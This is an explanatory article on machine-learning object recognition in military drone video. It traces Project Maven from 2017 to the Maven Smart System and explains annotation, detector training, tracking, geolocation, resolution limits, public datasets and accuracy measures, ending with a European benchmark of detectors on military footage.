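# Object recognition in military drone video and the path to automated target recognition

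## Drone video, its analysts and the case for automation

Object recognition in military drone video uses machine-learning software to find and label people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Armed forces first adopted it to save time for the analysts who watch the video. It has since become one input to targeting, the process of choosing what to attack. Engineers call software that looks specifically for military targets automatic target recognition (ATR), whether it draws boxes on an analyst's screen or guides a weapon. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video.

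### What the camera delivers and what the analyst does

A drone's camera mostly provides full-motion video, which is continuous footage in daylight or infrared. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a report by the nonprofit research institute RAND, describes the equipment and gives an unusually detailed account of the work around it, though its numbers are dated. The Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones each carried a colour camera for daylight and an infrared one for day or night, both running at about 30 frames a second. The cameras covered only tens or hundreds of square metres at a time, which people compared to looking through a soda straw. A crew following a car could not see what was happening two streets away.

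The Air Force measured its drone coverage in combat air patrols. One patrol kept a camera over an area around the clock, which took several aircraft in rotation. Pilots and sensor operators operated the aircraft by satellite link from places such as Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, while the video went to analysts at about a dozen ground stations around the world.

At the ground station, one analyst had to keep "eyes on" the video at all times. A second typed messages, mostly in chat rooms, to the pilot, the sensor operator and the ground unit that the drone was supporting. A supervisor oversaw both. The official crew was seven, but the larger stations usually worked with three or four. The crew's main product was its live exchange with the troops, and the screenshots and written reports that followed were largely a record of that exchange. Some of the watching was urgent, such as looking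 for people burying a roadside bomb. Much of it served to establish what RAND's researchers call "patterns of life", the ordinary activity that analysts need to know in order to notice something unusual.

Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that after a bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. But most of the work was the far duller job of counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide.

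People also miss more when they watch for longer or watch more screens at once. RAND drew on British experiments from the early 1970s in which volunteers watched staged prison footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. With one screen they caught every incident. With four or nine screens they caught 83 to 84 percent, and with sixteen they caught 64 percent or fewer. In another part of the work, the detection rate fell from 71 percent in the first hour to 62 percent in the second. RAND concluded that the Air Force was right to keep one person on each live feed that needed watching. But under this rule, more feeds require more analysts.

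### More video than people could watch

By about 2010 the Air Force was collecting more than 10,000 hours of video a month over Afghanistan and Iraq. A single patrol could require as many as 192 people, allowing for shifts, leave and illness, and 30 of them were video analysts. Gorgon Stare, the first of the wide-area cameras that followed, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second. Operators could extract ten or more separate views from its picture, each about the size of an ordinary drone camera's narrow "soda-straw" view. RAND researchers expected the total number of such views to rise from under 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, 3,900 views would require 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

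RAND rightly called that a fictitious "scare number", because actual crews were about half the official size and nobody had decided that every view needed live watching. But officials cited figures of the same order of magnitude. One told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had roughly 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015, which was not going to happen "because we don't have those people". Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, had already predicted in 2010 that it would end up "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", a line that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* took up. In June 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, told a conference that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic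 Aptitude* (2017).

It is hard to establish how much video went unwatched. RAND wrote in 2012 that analysts had to observe all the video the Air Force collected. Allen wrote in 2017 that most of the sensor data disappeared without anyone looking at it, and that a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of one drone's output. RAND may have been describing the live feed from the narrow camera, while Allen may have been describing everything the sensors recorded.

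Either way, the proposed remedy was software that would watch the video and alert a person when something of interest appeared. Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013), in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, a companion RAND study, recommended using such tools to direct analysts to the significant frames, and limiting the tools to specific kinds of target and terrain. RAND had warned the year before that the technology was not ready, and that nobody fully understood how fast or how accurate it would have to be. Accuracy has remained a concern for longer than readiness. An analyst who looks only when an alert comes will never see what the software misses, so the labour saved depends on how many misses the users can tolerate.

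### Project Maven

Kraus (2026) recounts how Project Maven began in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, had the idea of using AI on drone footage, and Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model was crude, but it put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared, and this was enough to impress Work.

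On 26 April he signed the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the handling of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State, starting with "object detection, classification, and alerts". The team had to organise the labelling of training images, find the computing power and fit the software into existing military systems in 90-day stretches.

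Allen reports that experts in industry and universities had advised the department to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting cars in drone video seemed to fit. Allen also saw a limit to that reasoning, since the same footage can inform targeting by helping to settle whether a person is taking direct part in hostilities and can therefore be attacked. Work's memorandum listed more "actionable intelligence" and better military decisions among the aims, along with relief for tired analysts.

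Cukor gave more detail in a conference talk that summer, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The first list had 38 classes of object, chosen with the Islamic State in mind. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and he said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". To train the software, people first had to mark and name the objects in more than 150,000 images by hand.

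Analysts working with US special operations forces first used the software in December 2017, on video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. It drew boxes around people, cars and different types of building and followed them from frame to frame. Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program, then turned each box into a position on a map, which analysts had previously done manually. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software labelled objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent after just over a week and six revisions.

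Manson's account, as Kraus relays it, is much less favorable. It places the deployment in Somalia, whereas Government Executive gives an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after they came to accept it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both sets of figures are given without a method, so they may not measure the same thing. Manson's version probably deserves more weight, because she had hundreds of interviews and several years of hindsight, while the officials were announcing an early success within weeks.

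By the end of 2018 Maven was running at more than 60 sites, even though Google, an early contractor, had decided not to renew its contract. At first users saw the boxes inside whatever program they already had for watching drone video. Cukor wanted a purpose-built platform. A prototype by the data-analysis company Palantir beat its rivals and became the Maven Smart System, which combines detections with other data for targeting and command. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, and from the spring of 2022 used it to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations.

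On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by 30 September, which gives it a protected line in the multi-year defence budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official who counted about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. Since then the Marine Corps has opened access to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. The user counts don't measure how many people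 act on labelled objects, because the platform has other uses. Palantir's demonstrations show it taking in more than 150 sources, of which drone video is one, and Terrill notes that Marines now file their routine situation reports through it.

### From a label to a strike

Suppose a drone's infrared camera picks up a warm shape on a dirt road. Detecting it means reporting that something is there, classifying it means saying that it is a truck, and identifying it means saying that the truck belongs to a particular militia. Everyday usage blurs the three terms, and officials often say "identify" when they mean "classify". Computer-vision researchers add to the confusion by using "detector" for a system that both detects and classifies, returning a box and a class name.

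Work's memorandum covered detection and classification. Identification is a different problem because the image alone is often not enough. A militia's pickup and a farmer's may be the same model and colour, so analysts have to distinguish them by where the truck has been, who got into it, or what someone said on an intercepted phone call. Even a correct identification does not settle whether anyone may lawfully attack the truck or should do so.

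US military doctrine divides the path to a strike, for targets that turn up at short notice, into six steps:

1. Find: a sensor or an analyst picks out something that might be a target.
2. Fix: the crew establishes what it is and where it is, precisely enough for a weapon.
3. Track: the camera stays on it, so that neither answer goes stale.
4. Target: staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the law and the rules of engagement, and ask a commander to approve or refuse.
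5. Engage: someone fires.
6. Assess: analysts look at the result, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

Fixed objects such as a bunker or a depot usually go through a slower cycle, in which staff build a file over days or weeks and put the object on a list well before any aircraft takes off. In both cases, an object or place is a proposed target when a person or program has put it forward but nobody has yet approved an attack on it. The software of December 2017 helped to find and track objects and to determine their map positions, which is half of fixing. The Maven Smart System also extends into the fourth step.

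Even so, it remains a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The same recognition software could be used in either, to display detections on an analyst's screen or to steer a drone into whatever it has classified as a tank.

There are two arrangements between full human decision and none. In one, a person must approve each attack, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". In the other, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it, with the human "on the loop". The two look alike while the operator is attentive and the radio link holds, but if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off and doesn't respond, the machine strikes only under the second arrangement. Some missile-defence systems have a mode of this second kind, since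 an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. How useful a veto is depends on how much time and information the person has to use it.

Kraus concludes from Manson's reporting that Maven's detections let people play a smaller part in targeting than before, and that this narrows the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting, even though a person still gives final approval.

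## How software finds and labels objects in drone video

A detector returns boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train it on many images in which people have already drawn boxes around objects such as trucks, instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like. They adjust the model until its boxes resemble the human ones. Much of what the software can later report therefore depends on the people who draw those boxes and the instructions they follow.

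### Drawing the boxes

An annotation is a box around an object plus a class name from a fixed list. Project Maven's first list had 38 classes. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) uses KIIT-MiTA, a small public set of drone images with only seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. The list has no class for civilians, so a detector trained on it can only report a farmer in a field as a soldier or leave him out. If it detects an ambulance, it labels it a "vehicle", the same as an army truck.

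Annotators also need rules for awkward cases. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules used to label a collection of satellite images of the same name. Staff from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a satellite firm and the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies built the collection. Annotators drew tight, upright boxes around each object and skipped objects less than about 20 percent visible. They wrote "pickup truck" or "cargo truck" only when confident, and otherwise used "truck". In dense neighbourhoods they were supposed to box every building separately, but did not always manage to.

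Annotators then checked one another's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates and unfinished tiles. Finally, experts labelled a sample of each batch themselves and compared their boxes with the annotators'. A batch passed if at least 75 percent of the annotators' boxes in the sample matched an expert's box and the annotators had found at least 95 percent of the experts' objects.

Labeling video by hand is slow. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) reports that a person marking every frame by hand produces about 0.14 good boxes per second, or one every seven seconds, compared with roughly 0.75 per second using its software-assisted method. At the manual rate, one person would need about 5,000 hours to draw the 2.5 million boxes in VisDrone, a large public set of drone images, not including time for checking them.

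For Maven, Cukor described preparing the video as "inherently governmental" work, and he had a large group of analysts and engineers doing it. He had also hired a data-labelling company to work on both classified and unclassified networks, according to the Department of Defense. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent images for its part of Maven to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, which splits such jobs into tiny tasks for online workers in countries such as Venezuela and Indonesia. Those workers marked buildings, trees and other objects without knowing that they were working for Google or the military. Cheap labour was appealing because so many images needed labels. Allen reported that the team wanted to go from 150,000 labelled images to a million by the end of January 2018, because the software had to cope with many altitudes, camera angles,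 resolutions and densities of objects.

Demand for labelling has continued. NGA has since taken over much of Maven, and NGA (2024) said the programme's algorithms rely "heavily on robust data labeling" when it invited bids for its largest labelling contract so far. Enabled Intelligence won the contract, which is worth up to $708 million over at most seven years, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025). The startup specialises in labelling for classified systems, so its annotators presumably know whom they are working for.

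### When annotators disagree

Two careful people rarely draw the same box around an object. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, sort the differences into five kinds: a badly placed edge, a wrong class, a missed object, a box with nothing relevant in it, and a disagreement about whether something is one object or several. A line of vehicles half hidden under trees could easily produce all five. For *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (2021), seven experts marked the same scene, and even their boxes differed noticeably, both between experts and between frames marked by the same expert.

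The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 20 pixels wide and 10 high, and the second is shifted 5 pixels to the right, they share 15 × 10 = 150 pixels. Together they cover 200 + 200 − 150 = 250 pixels, so the IoU is 150/250 = 0.6. If the second box also sits 2 pixels lower, the overlap shrinks to 15 × 8 = 120 pixels and the IoU to 120/280, or 0.43. Many tests require an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match, so this second pair would count as a miss, although an analyst would say that both boxes were on the same truck.

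Class names need a different measure, because a high rate of raw agreement can occur by chance. If 95 percent of the vehicles in a set are cars, two annotators who assigned names at random in that proportion would agree about 90 percent of the time. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, propose a measure that corrects for this. Their method pairs the annotators' boxes by overlap and then compares the class names, counting an object that one annotator left out as a disagreement. The score is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

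Most collections keep only one person's boxes for each image, which hides disagreement between annotators without removing it. If one annotator calls a pickup a truck and another calls a similar one a car, the detector receives contradictory examples and tends to produce middling scores for both labels. Omissions also hurt performance. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst cite an experiment in which leaving out 20 percent of the training objects lowered a detector's benchmark score from about 70 to 65 out of 100.

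Contradictory labels also limit what a test can measure, because a detector cannot agree with two people who disagree with each other. The same researchers studied a collection of everyday photographs, 5,000 of which two people had labelled independently. They estimated that no detector could score above roughly 63 to 68 out of 100 on the collection, and the best detectors had already reached that range. The limit may well be lower for aerial images, since people find it harder to draw consistent boxes around small, blurred objects.

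### Training the detector

A detector contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training they produce useless boxes. The training software compares each predicted box with the annotator's and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the error. In its simplest form the loss has two parts:

loss = class loss + λ × box loss

Here λ is a number engineers choose to set how much the position of the box matters compared with its label. A common class loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A simple box loss is 1 − IoU.

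Suppose an annotator has marked a truck. The half-trained model gives "truck" a probability of 0.5, and its box overlaps the annotator's with an IoU of 0.6. With λ = 1, the class loss is 0.69, the box loss is 0.40 and the total is 1.09. The software calculates how the total would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total. After many such steps, the model might give "truck" a probability of 0.9 with an IoU of 0.8, for a total of 0.31. Some detectors, including the one that Shuvo and colleagues trained, add a third term for whether the box contains an object.

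Such a loss function doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so it penalizes mistaking a bus for a tank as much as mistaking a tank for a bus, unless engineers weight one error more heavily.

Few developers train a detector from scratch. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made detectors on European military footage. Almost all of those detectors had already been trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs whose classes include apples, clocks and suitcases. Much of what a network learns from these photographs about edges, textures and shapes carries over to other images. Developers can then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on a smaller set of images closer to the real task. Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned in batches of up to 16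 images and went through the whole set 100 times.

With that much repetition, a model can memorise its training images, so developers hold some images back for testing. In *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020) divided VisDrone's still images into 6,471 for training, 548 for comparing versions of a model during development, and 3,190 for testing. The three groups come from different locations but show similar kinds of scene, so a good result is evidence that a detector can cope with a new street, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with a desert.

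### From video frame to map

In use, the software keeps its weights fixed and processes one frame after another. It usually shrinks each frame first, often to 640 by 640 pixels, to save computing time. It can instead cut the frame into tiles and process each at full resolution. Lam and colleagues did this with xView, cutting images about 3,000 pixels across into tiles of 300. Tiling preserves small objects, but it multiplies the computation and splits objects on tile edges.

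Many detectors return several overlapping boxes for one truck, because neighbouring parts of the network all respond to it. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the extras. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

This works well unless real objects are close together. *cofga* (2021), a collection of finely classified aerial images, notes in a comparison with xView that upright boxes include pixels outside the object, and that neighbouring boxes overlap in crowded scenes. For example, two lorries, each 16.5 m long and 2.5 m wide, might be parked side by side at 45 degrees to the edge of the picture, with 3 m between their centre lines. The upright box around each would be a square with sides of about 13.4 m, and the two squares would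 have an IoU of about 0.55. If the software deletes one of any two boxes with an IoU above 0.5, it will report only one lorry.

The software then applies a threshold, the confidence score below which it does not show a detection to the analyst. Suppose the detector returns five boxes, with scores of 0.91, 0.74, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.12. At a threshold of 0.5, the analyst sees three of them. At 0.3, a fourth appears, which might be a half-hidden truck or a shed mistaken for one. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, but lowers precision, the share of its reports that are correct. The confidence score may not equal the probability that the label is right, so a detection that scores above 0.5 is not necessarily more likely to be right than wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, an analyst who sees no boxes cannot tell whether the highest score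 in the frame was 0.02 or 0.49.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. A common kind of tracker predicts where each box should be in the next frame, matches new detections to the predictions by overlap, and gives matched boxes the same number. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, so its successive boxes overlap almost entirely. The wide-area camera Gorgon Stare captures two frames a second, so the car would move 7.5 metres between frames, more than its own length. Its successive boxes might not overlap at all, and the tracker would have to rely on the prediction. The drone moves as well, so the software normally has to align the frames to separate the car's motion from the camera's.

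If the detector misses a car for a few frames, the tracker continues the car's predicted path for a while before dropping the track. The same feature can cause a more serious mistake. If two white pickups drive under a bridge and come out in a different order, the tracker may swap their ID numbers. Analysts identify a vehicle partly by where it has been, so they may then attribute one truck's history to the other.

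Finally, the software converts the object's position in the picture into a position on the ground, as Minotaur did for Maven in 2017. It uses the aircraft's location, the camera's direction and the lens's focal length to calculate a line from the camera through the centre of the box, then finds where that line meets a stored model of the terrain. The effect of small errors grows with distance, and can put a correctly boxed truck on the house next door. At a range of 5,000 m, an error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's direction shifts the point sideways by about 9 m. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the same error in its tilt shifts the point by about 17 m along the ground.

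### YOLO, DETR and classes named in words

Most current detectors belong to one of two families. One is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which dates from 2016. Its networks cover the image with a grid of positions and predict whether there is an object at each one, what class it belongs to and where its edges are. They are fast because they do this in one pass. Shuvo and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per image for a small version, while frames of ordinary video are 33 milliseconds apart. Neighbouring positions often report the same object, so most versions need non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates.

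DETR, short for "detection transformer", starts with a fixed number of empty slots, typically a few hundred. Each slot can draw on the whole image and ends up holding either one object or nothing. During training, the software pairs each annotated object with exactly one slot and penalises any other slot that reports it, so the model learns to avoid duplicates and needs no separate step to delete them. Because the slots draw on the whole image, an object's surroundings can also influence its label. For example, a blurred rectangle is more likely to be a vehicle if it is on a road than on a roof. The first version needed a lot of computing and did poorly on small objects, but later versions have reduced both problems. The families are also converging, since YOLO's tenth version dropped non-maximum suppression. A DETR model did best overall in the comparison by Liezenga and colleagues.

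Ordinary versions of both families can only report the classes they were trained on. To add "fuel truck", someone has to collect images of fuel trucks, draw boxes around the trucks, and retrain the model. Open-vocabulary detectors remove that step. YOLO-World, one of the detectors Liezenga and colleagues tested, learned from images paired with captions and descriptions. A text model converts a phrase into a list of numbers, the detector converts each region of the image into a list of the same length, and the score reflects how close the two lists are. The user can type "fuel truck" and get boxes without anyone having labelled fuel trucks for the purpose. The software can convert the phrases in advance, so the detector is still fast enough for video.

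Vision-language models answer questions about an image in sentences. For example, a user could ask whether a truck is carrying anything. These models generally need more computing power than a detector.

Both kinds of model still depend on their training data. Captions on the web describe many pickups photographed from the roadside and probably very few armoured vehicles photographed from 5,000 m up. An open-vocabulary detector will also score any phrase, even if no image could show whether it applies, so it would score "militia truck" as readily as "truck". Its users decide which classes to look for as they type, whereas a fixed list is decided in advance and others can read it and object.

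### How many pixels a target covers

All these methods depend on how much of the target reaches the sensor. For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is:

ground size per pixel = distance × pixel pitch / focal length

Pixel pitch is the spacing of the light-sensitive elements on the sensor. With a pitch of 5 micrometres and a 100 mm lens, each pixel spans 5,000 × 0.000005 / 0.1 = 0.25 m of ground at a distance of 5,000 m. A car 4.5 m long is then 18 pixels long and about 7 wide, or about 126 pixels in all. A person seen from above, half a metre across the shoulders, is 2 pixels wide.

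A longer lens shows more detail but narrows the view, which is the "soda straw" problem again. With a 500 mm lens, each pixel covers 5 cm and the car is 90 pixels long, but a picture 1,920 pixels wide takes in 96 m of ground, down from 480 m. Infrared cameras usually have coarser sensors. With a pixel pitch of 12 micrometres and the original 100 mm lens, each pixel covers 0.6 m and the car is 7 or 8 pixels long. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, each pixel also covers twice as much ground along the line of sight.

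Each pixel records roughly the average light from its patch of ground. Any detail much smaller than the patch blends into its surroundings, and similar objects mostly differ in small details. If each pixel covers 25 cm of ground, a machine gun on the back of a pickup may be only 10 cm across, less than half a pixel, and so may a length of pipe. A rifle and a shovel would each be a faint streak a few pixels long. The outline, overall brightness and shadow remain visible, which is often enough to distinguish a car from a bus but seldom an armed pickup from a loaded one. Haze, vibration and video compression remove more detail. Enlarging the picture adds pixels but no information about the scene. Movement helps an analyst or a detector notice a speck on a road, but reveals little about what the speck is carrying.

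The software then discards more detail when it shrinks the frame. Reducing the width from 1,920 pixels to 640 shrinks the 18-pixel car to 6 pixels. Small objects also leave less room for error in placing the box. A box that is off by 2 pixels in both directions has an IoU of about 0.47 with the correct box around an 18-by-7-pixel car, so a test with a cut-off of 0.5 would count it as a miss. The same error around a car ten times as long and wide in the picture would leave an IoU of 0.92. Researchers commonly call an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. The example car covers about an eighth of that.

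Each pixel in xView covers 0.3 m, close to the figure in the worked example. In 2018, Lam and colleagues trained a baseline detector on the dataset. It did well on aircraft, which are large and usually stand on plain runways, but scored under 1 out of 100 on pickup trucks, despite having more than a thousand training examples of them. Newer detectors are better, but they still work with images of the same resolution.

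One answer is to use fewer, broader classes. *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019) merged 22 of xView's classes into a single vehicle class. Liezenga and colleagues likewise used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", for their military footage, mainly so that they could test detectors trained on civilian images. They acknowledged that an operator would then have to judge how threatening each vehicle was.

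### What the public images contain

Armed forces keep most of their labelled video secret, so outside researchers, and some defence companies, work with a handful of public collections.

| Collection | Source of images | Size | Classes | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Everyday photographs | 328,000 images | 91 | 2.5 million |
| xView | Satellite | 1,127 images | 60 | About 1 million |
| VisDrone | Commercial drones | 10,209 images and 263 video clips | 10 | Over 2.5 million |
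| KIIT-MiTA | Drones | 1,700 images | 7 | Over 4,100 |

xView's strength is its variety of places. Lam and colleagues chose images of mines, ports, airfields, towns and countryside on several continents, covering more than 1,400 square kilometres. But the classes are very uneven in size. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports hundreds of thousands of examples for the most common and fewer than 1,000 for the rarest. A model can reach a low average loss on such data by doing well on buildings and small cars, even if it does poorly on the rest. Because satellite images are stills, xView also can't be used to train a tracker.

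VisDrone is closer to the view from a military drone. Zhu and colleagues filmed it with DJI drones over 14 Chinese cities, drew all the boxes by hand and had them cross-checked. They also recorded how much of each object was hidden behind other things. The scenes are crowded, with 54 objects in the average training image according to *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021), and some were shot at night. The ten classes are pedestrians, cars, buses, bicycles and similar city traffic, so a detector trained on VisDrone learns from many small objects seen from above but never from a tank under a camouflage net. Liezenga and colleagues found that a detector trained on civilian vehicles drew its box around a tank's hull alone, while their annotators had included the gun barrel. If a barrel sticks out 3 m beyond a 7 m hull, a side-on box that leaves it out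 has an IoU of at most 0.7, even though the detector has found the tank.

### Synthetic training images

When real images are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. A program places a three-dimensional model of a vehicle in a simulated scene. Because the program sets the vehicle's position, it can draw an exact box around the vehicle at no extra cost. It can also vary the angle, weather and distance.

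The hard part is making the result resemble what a real sensor records. Shuvo and colleagues produced "thermal" pictures by converting ordinary drone photographs to grey and recolouring them so that bright areas looked hot. But an object's brightness in a photograph doesn't show its temperature. A dark truck with a warm engine would look hot in a real infrared image and cold in theirs, so their good results on these pictures are weak evidence of performance with an infrared camera.

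Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, used a more elaborate method. They wanted to detect small drones from the ground, rather than objects on the ground from drones, but they faced the same shortage of labelled infrared images. They generated 1,362 infrared-looking backgrounds, placed drone models in them at random positions and angles, and added fog, blur and sensor noise. This gave them 20,000 scenes containing nearly 30,000 drones, with boxes drawn around the drones automatically. They trained three types of detector on these scenes, on 100 real infrared images, or on the scenes and then the real images, and tested them all on 3,000 other real images.

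For two of the three detector types, training on the 20,000 synthetic scenes alone worked no better than training on the 100 real images. Training on the synthetic scenes and then the real images beat training on the real images alone for all three. The largest gain was for an older type of detector, whose score rose from about 1 out of 100 with real images alone to about 35 with both. The detectors seem to have learned the shape of a drone from the synthetic scenes and its appearance in infrared from the real images.

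The researchers' measurements suggest why both were necessary. Real drones warm up unevenly, and the sharpness of their edges varied more than four times as much as that of the rendered ones. Infrared cameras also adjust contrast automatically for each scene, which the synthetic images did not reproduce. The real collections differed considerably from one another for similar reasons, so even real images from one camera may be a poor substitute for images from another.

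## How often the labels are wrong, and why

A detector can report an object that is not there or miss one that is. A wrong class name involves both errors. If the detector labels a bus "tank", it has reported a false tank and missed a bus. Engineers measure the two errors separately.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision and recall are the two shares that a change of threshold trades against each other:

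precision = correct reports / all reports

recall = correct reports / all objects present

Suppose a clip contains five trucks and the detector returns six boxes. The table sorts the boxes by confidence score and recalculates both measures after each one.

| Confidence score | Really a truck? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.88 | Yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
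| 0.81 | No | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.66 | Yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.52 | No | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.34 | Yes | 4/6 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |

With the threshold at 0.85, the analyst sees two boxes, both correct, and misses three trucks. At 0.3, the analyst sees all six boxes and misses one truck, but has to discard two false ones. Lowering the threshold further would not help the analyst find the fifth truck, because the detector never put a box on it.

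Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. It is the average, over all the trucks, of the precision in the row where each truck first turns up, with zero counted for any truck the detector never found. Here that gives (100 + 100 + 75 + 67 + 0) / 5, or about 68%. Benchmarks calculate a finer-grained version of this average for each class, then average the results over the classes.

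AP is not the percentage of the time a detector is right, and two detectors with the same AP can be very different for an analyst to work with. A detector that finds 30% of the trucks with no false reports has an AP of 30%, and so does one that finds every truck but gets 70% of its boxes wrong at every threshold.

The score also depends on how closely a box has to fit. Under "AP at 0.5", a box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box (the IoU) is at least 0.5. A stricter version averages AP over ten cut-offs, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A box with an IoU of 0.6 passes at three of those cut-offs and fails at seven. At each cut-off it fails, the box counts as a false report and the truck under it counts as missed.

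Officials and journalists mostly quote "accuracy", which is not well defined for a detector. Accuracy is normally the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to report nothing, but nobody can count the places in a video frame where the software correctly drew no box. So a figure of "60 percent accurate" could be precision, recall, or the share of detected objects given the correct class name.

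### A test on European military footage

One of the few public tests on military scenes is the comparison by Liezenga and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research institute TNO and at companies and institutes in five other European countries. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos that a European Defence Fund project called STORE had recorded at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The frames show people, civilian cars and vans, and armoured vehicles, including T-72 tanks and self-propelled howitzers. Trees and rain hide some of them. A common worry with well-known benchmarks is that developers have trained their models on them. No developer could have trained a public model on this footage, because the project has kept it private.

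The researchers tested eight model families, six from the YOLO line and two from the DETR line. They ran each model as released, and again after further training on VisDrone's civilian drone images. They merged all classes into "person" and "vehicle". The table gives AP at 0.5, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | Further training | From the air | From the ground | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
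| YOLO11, largest version | None | 13.3 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| YOLO11, largest version | VisDrone | 18.8 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| RT-DETR, medium version | None | 17.5 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| RT-DETR, medium version | VisDrone | 27.1 | 18.9 | 26.7 |
| RT-DETR, large version | None | 18.7 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| RT-DETR, large version | VisDrone | 25.8 | 21.9 | 27.3 |

The 29.3% in the last column was the best overall result of any model, and the best result from the air was 27.1%. Under the stricter measure, the top score was about 59% for large objects and 8% for small ones (under 32 by 32 pixels). No model reached 10% on small objects seen from the air.

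None of these models was trained on military data, so their scores measure how well civilian detectors transfer to military subjects. A detector trained on tanks should do much better. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, but they did not try it and so cannot say how much it would help.

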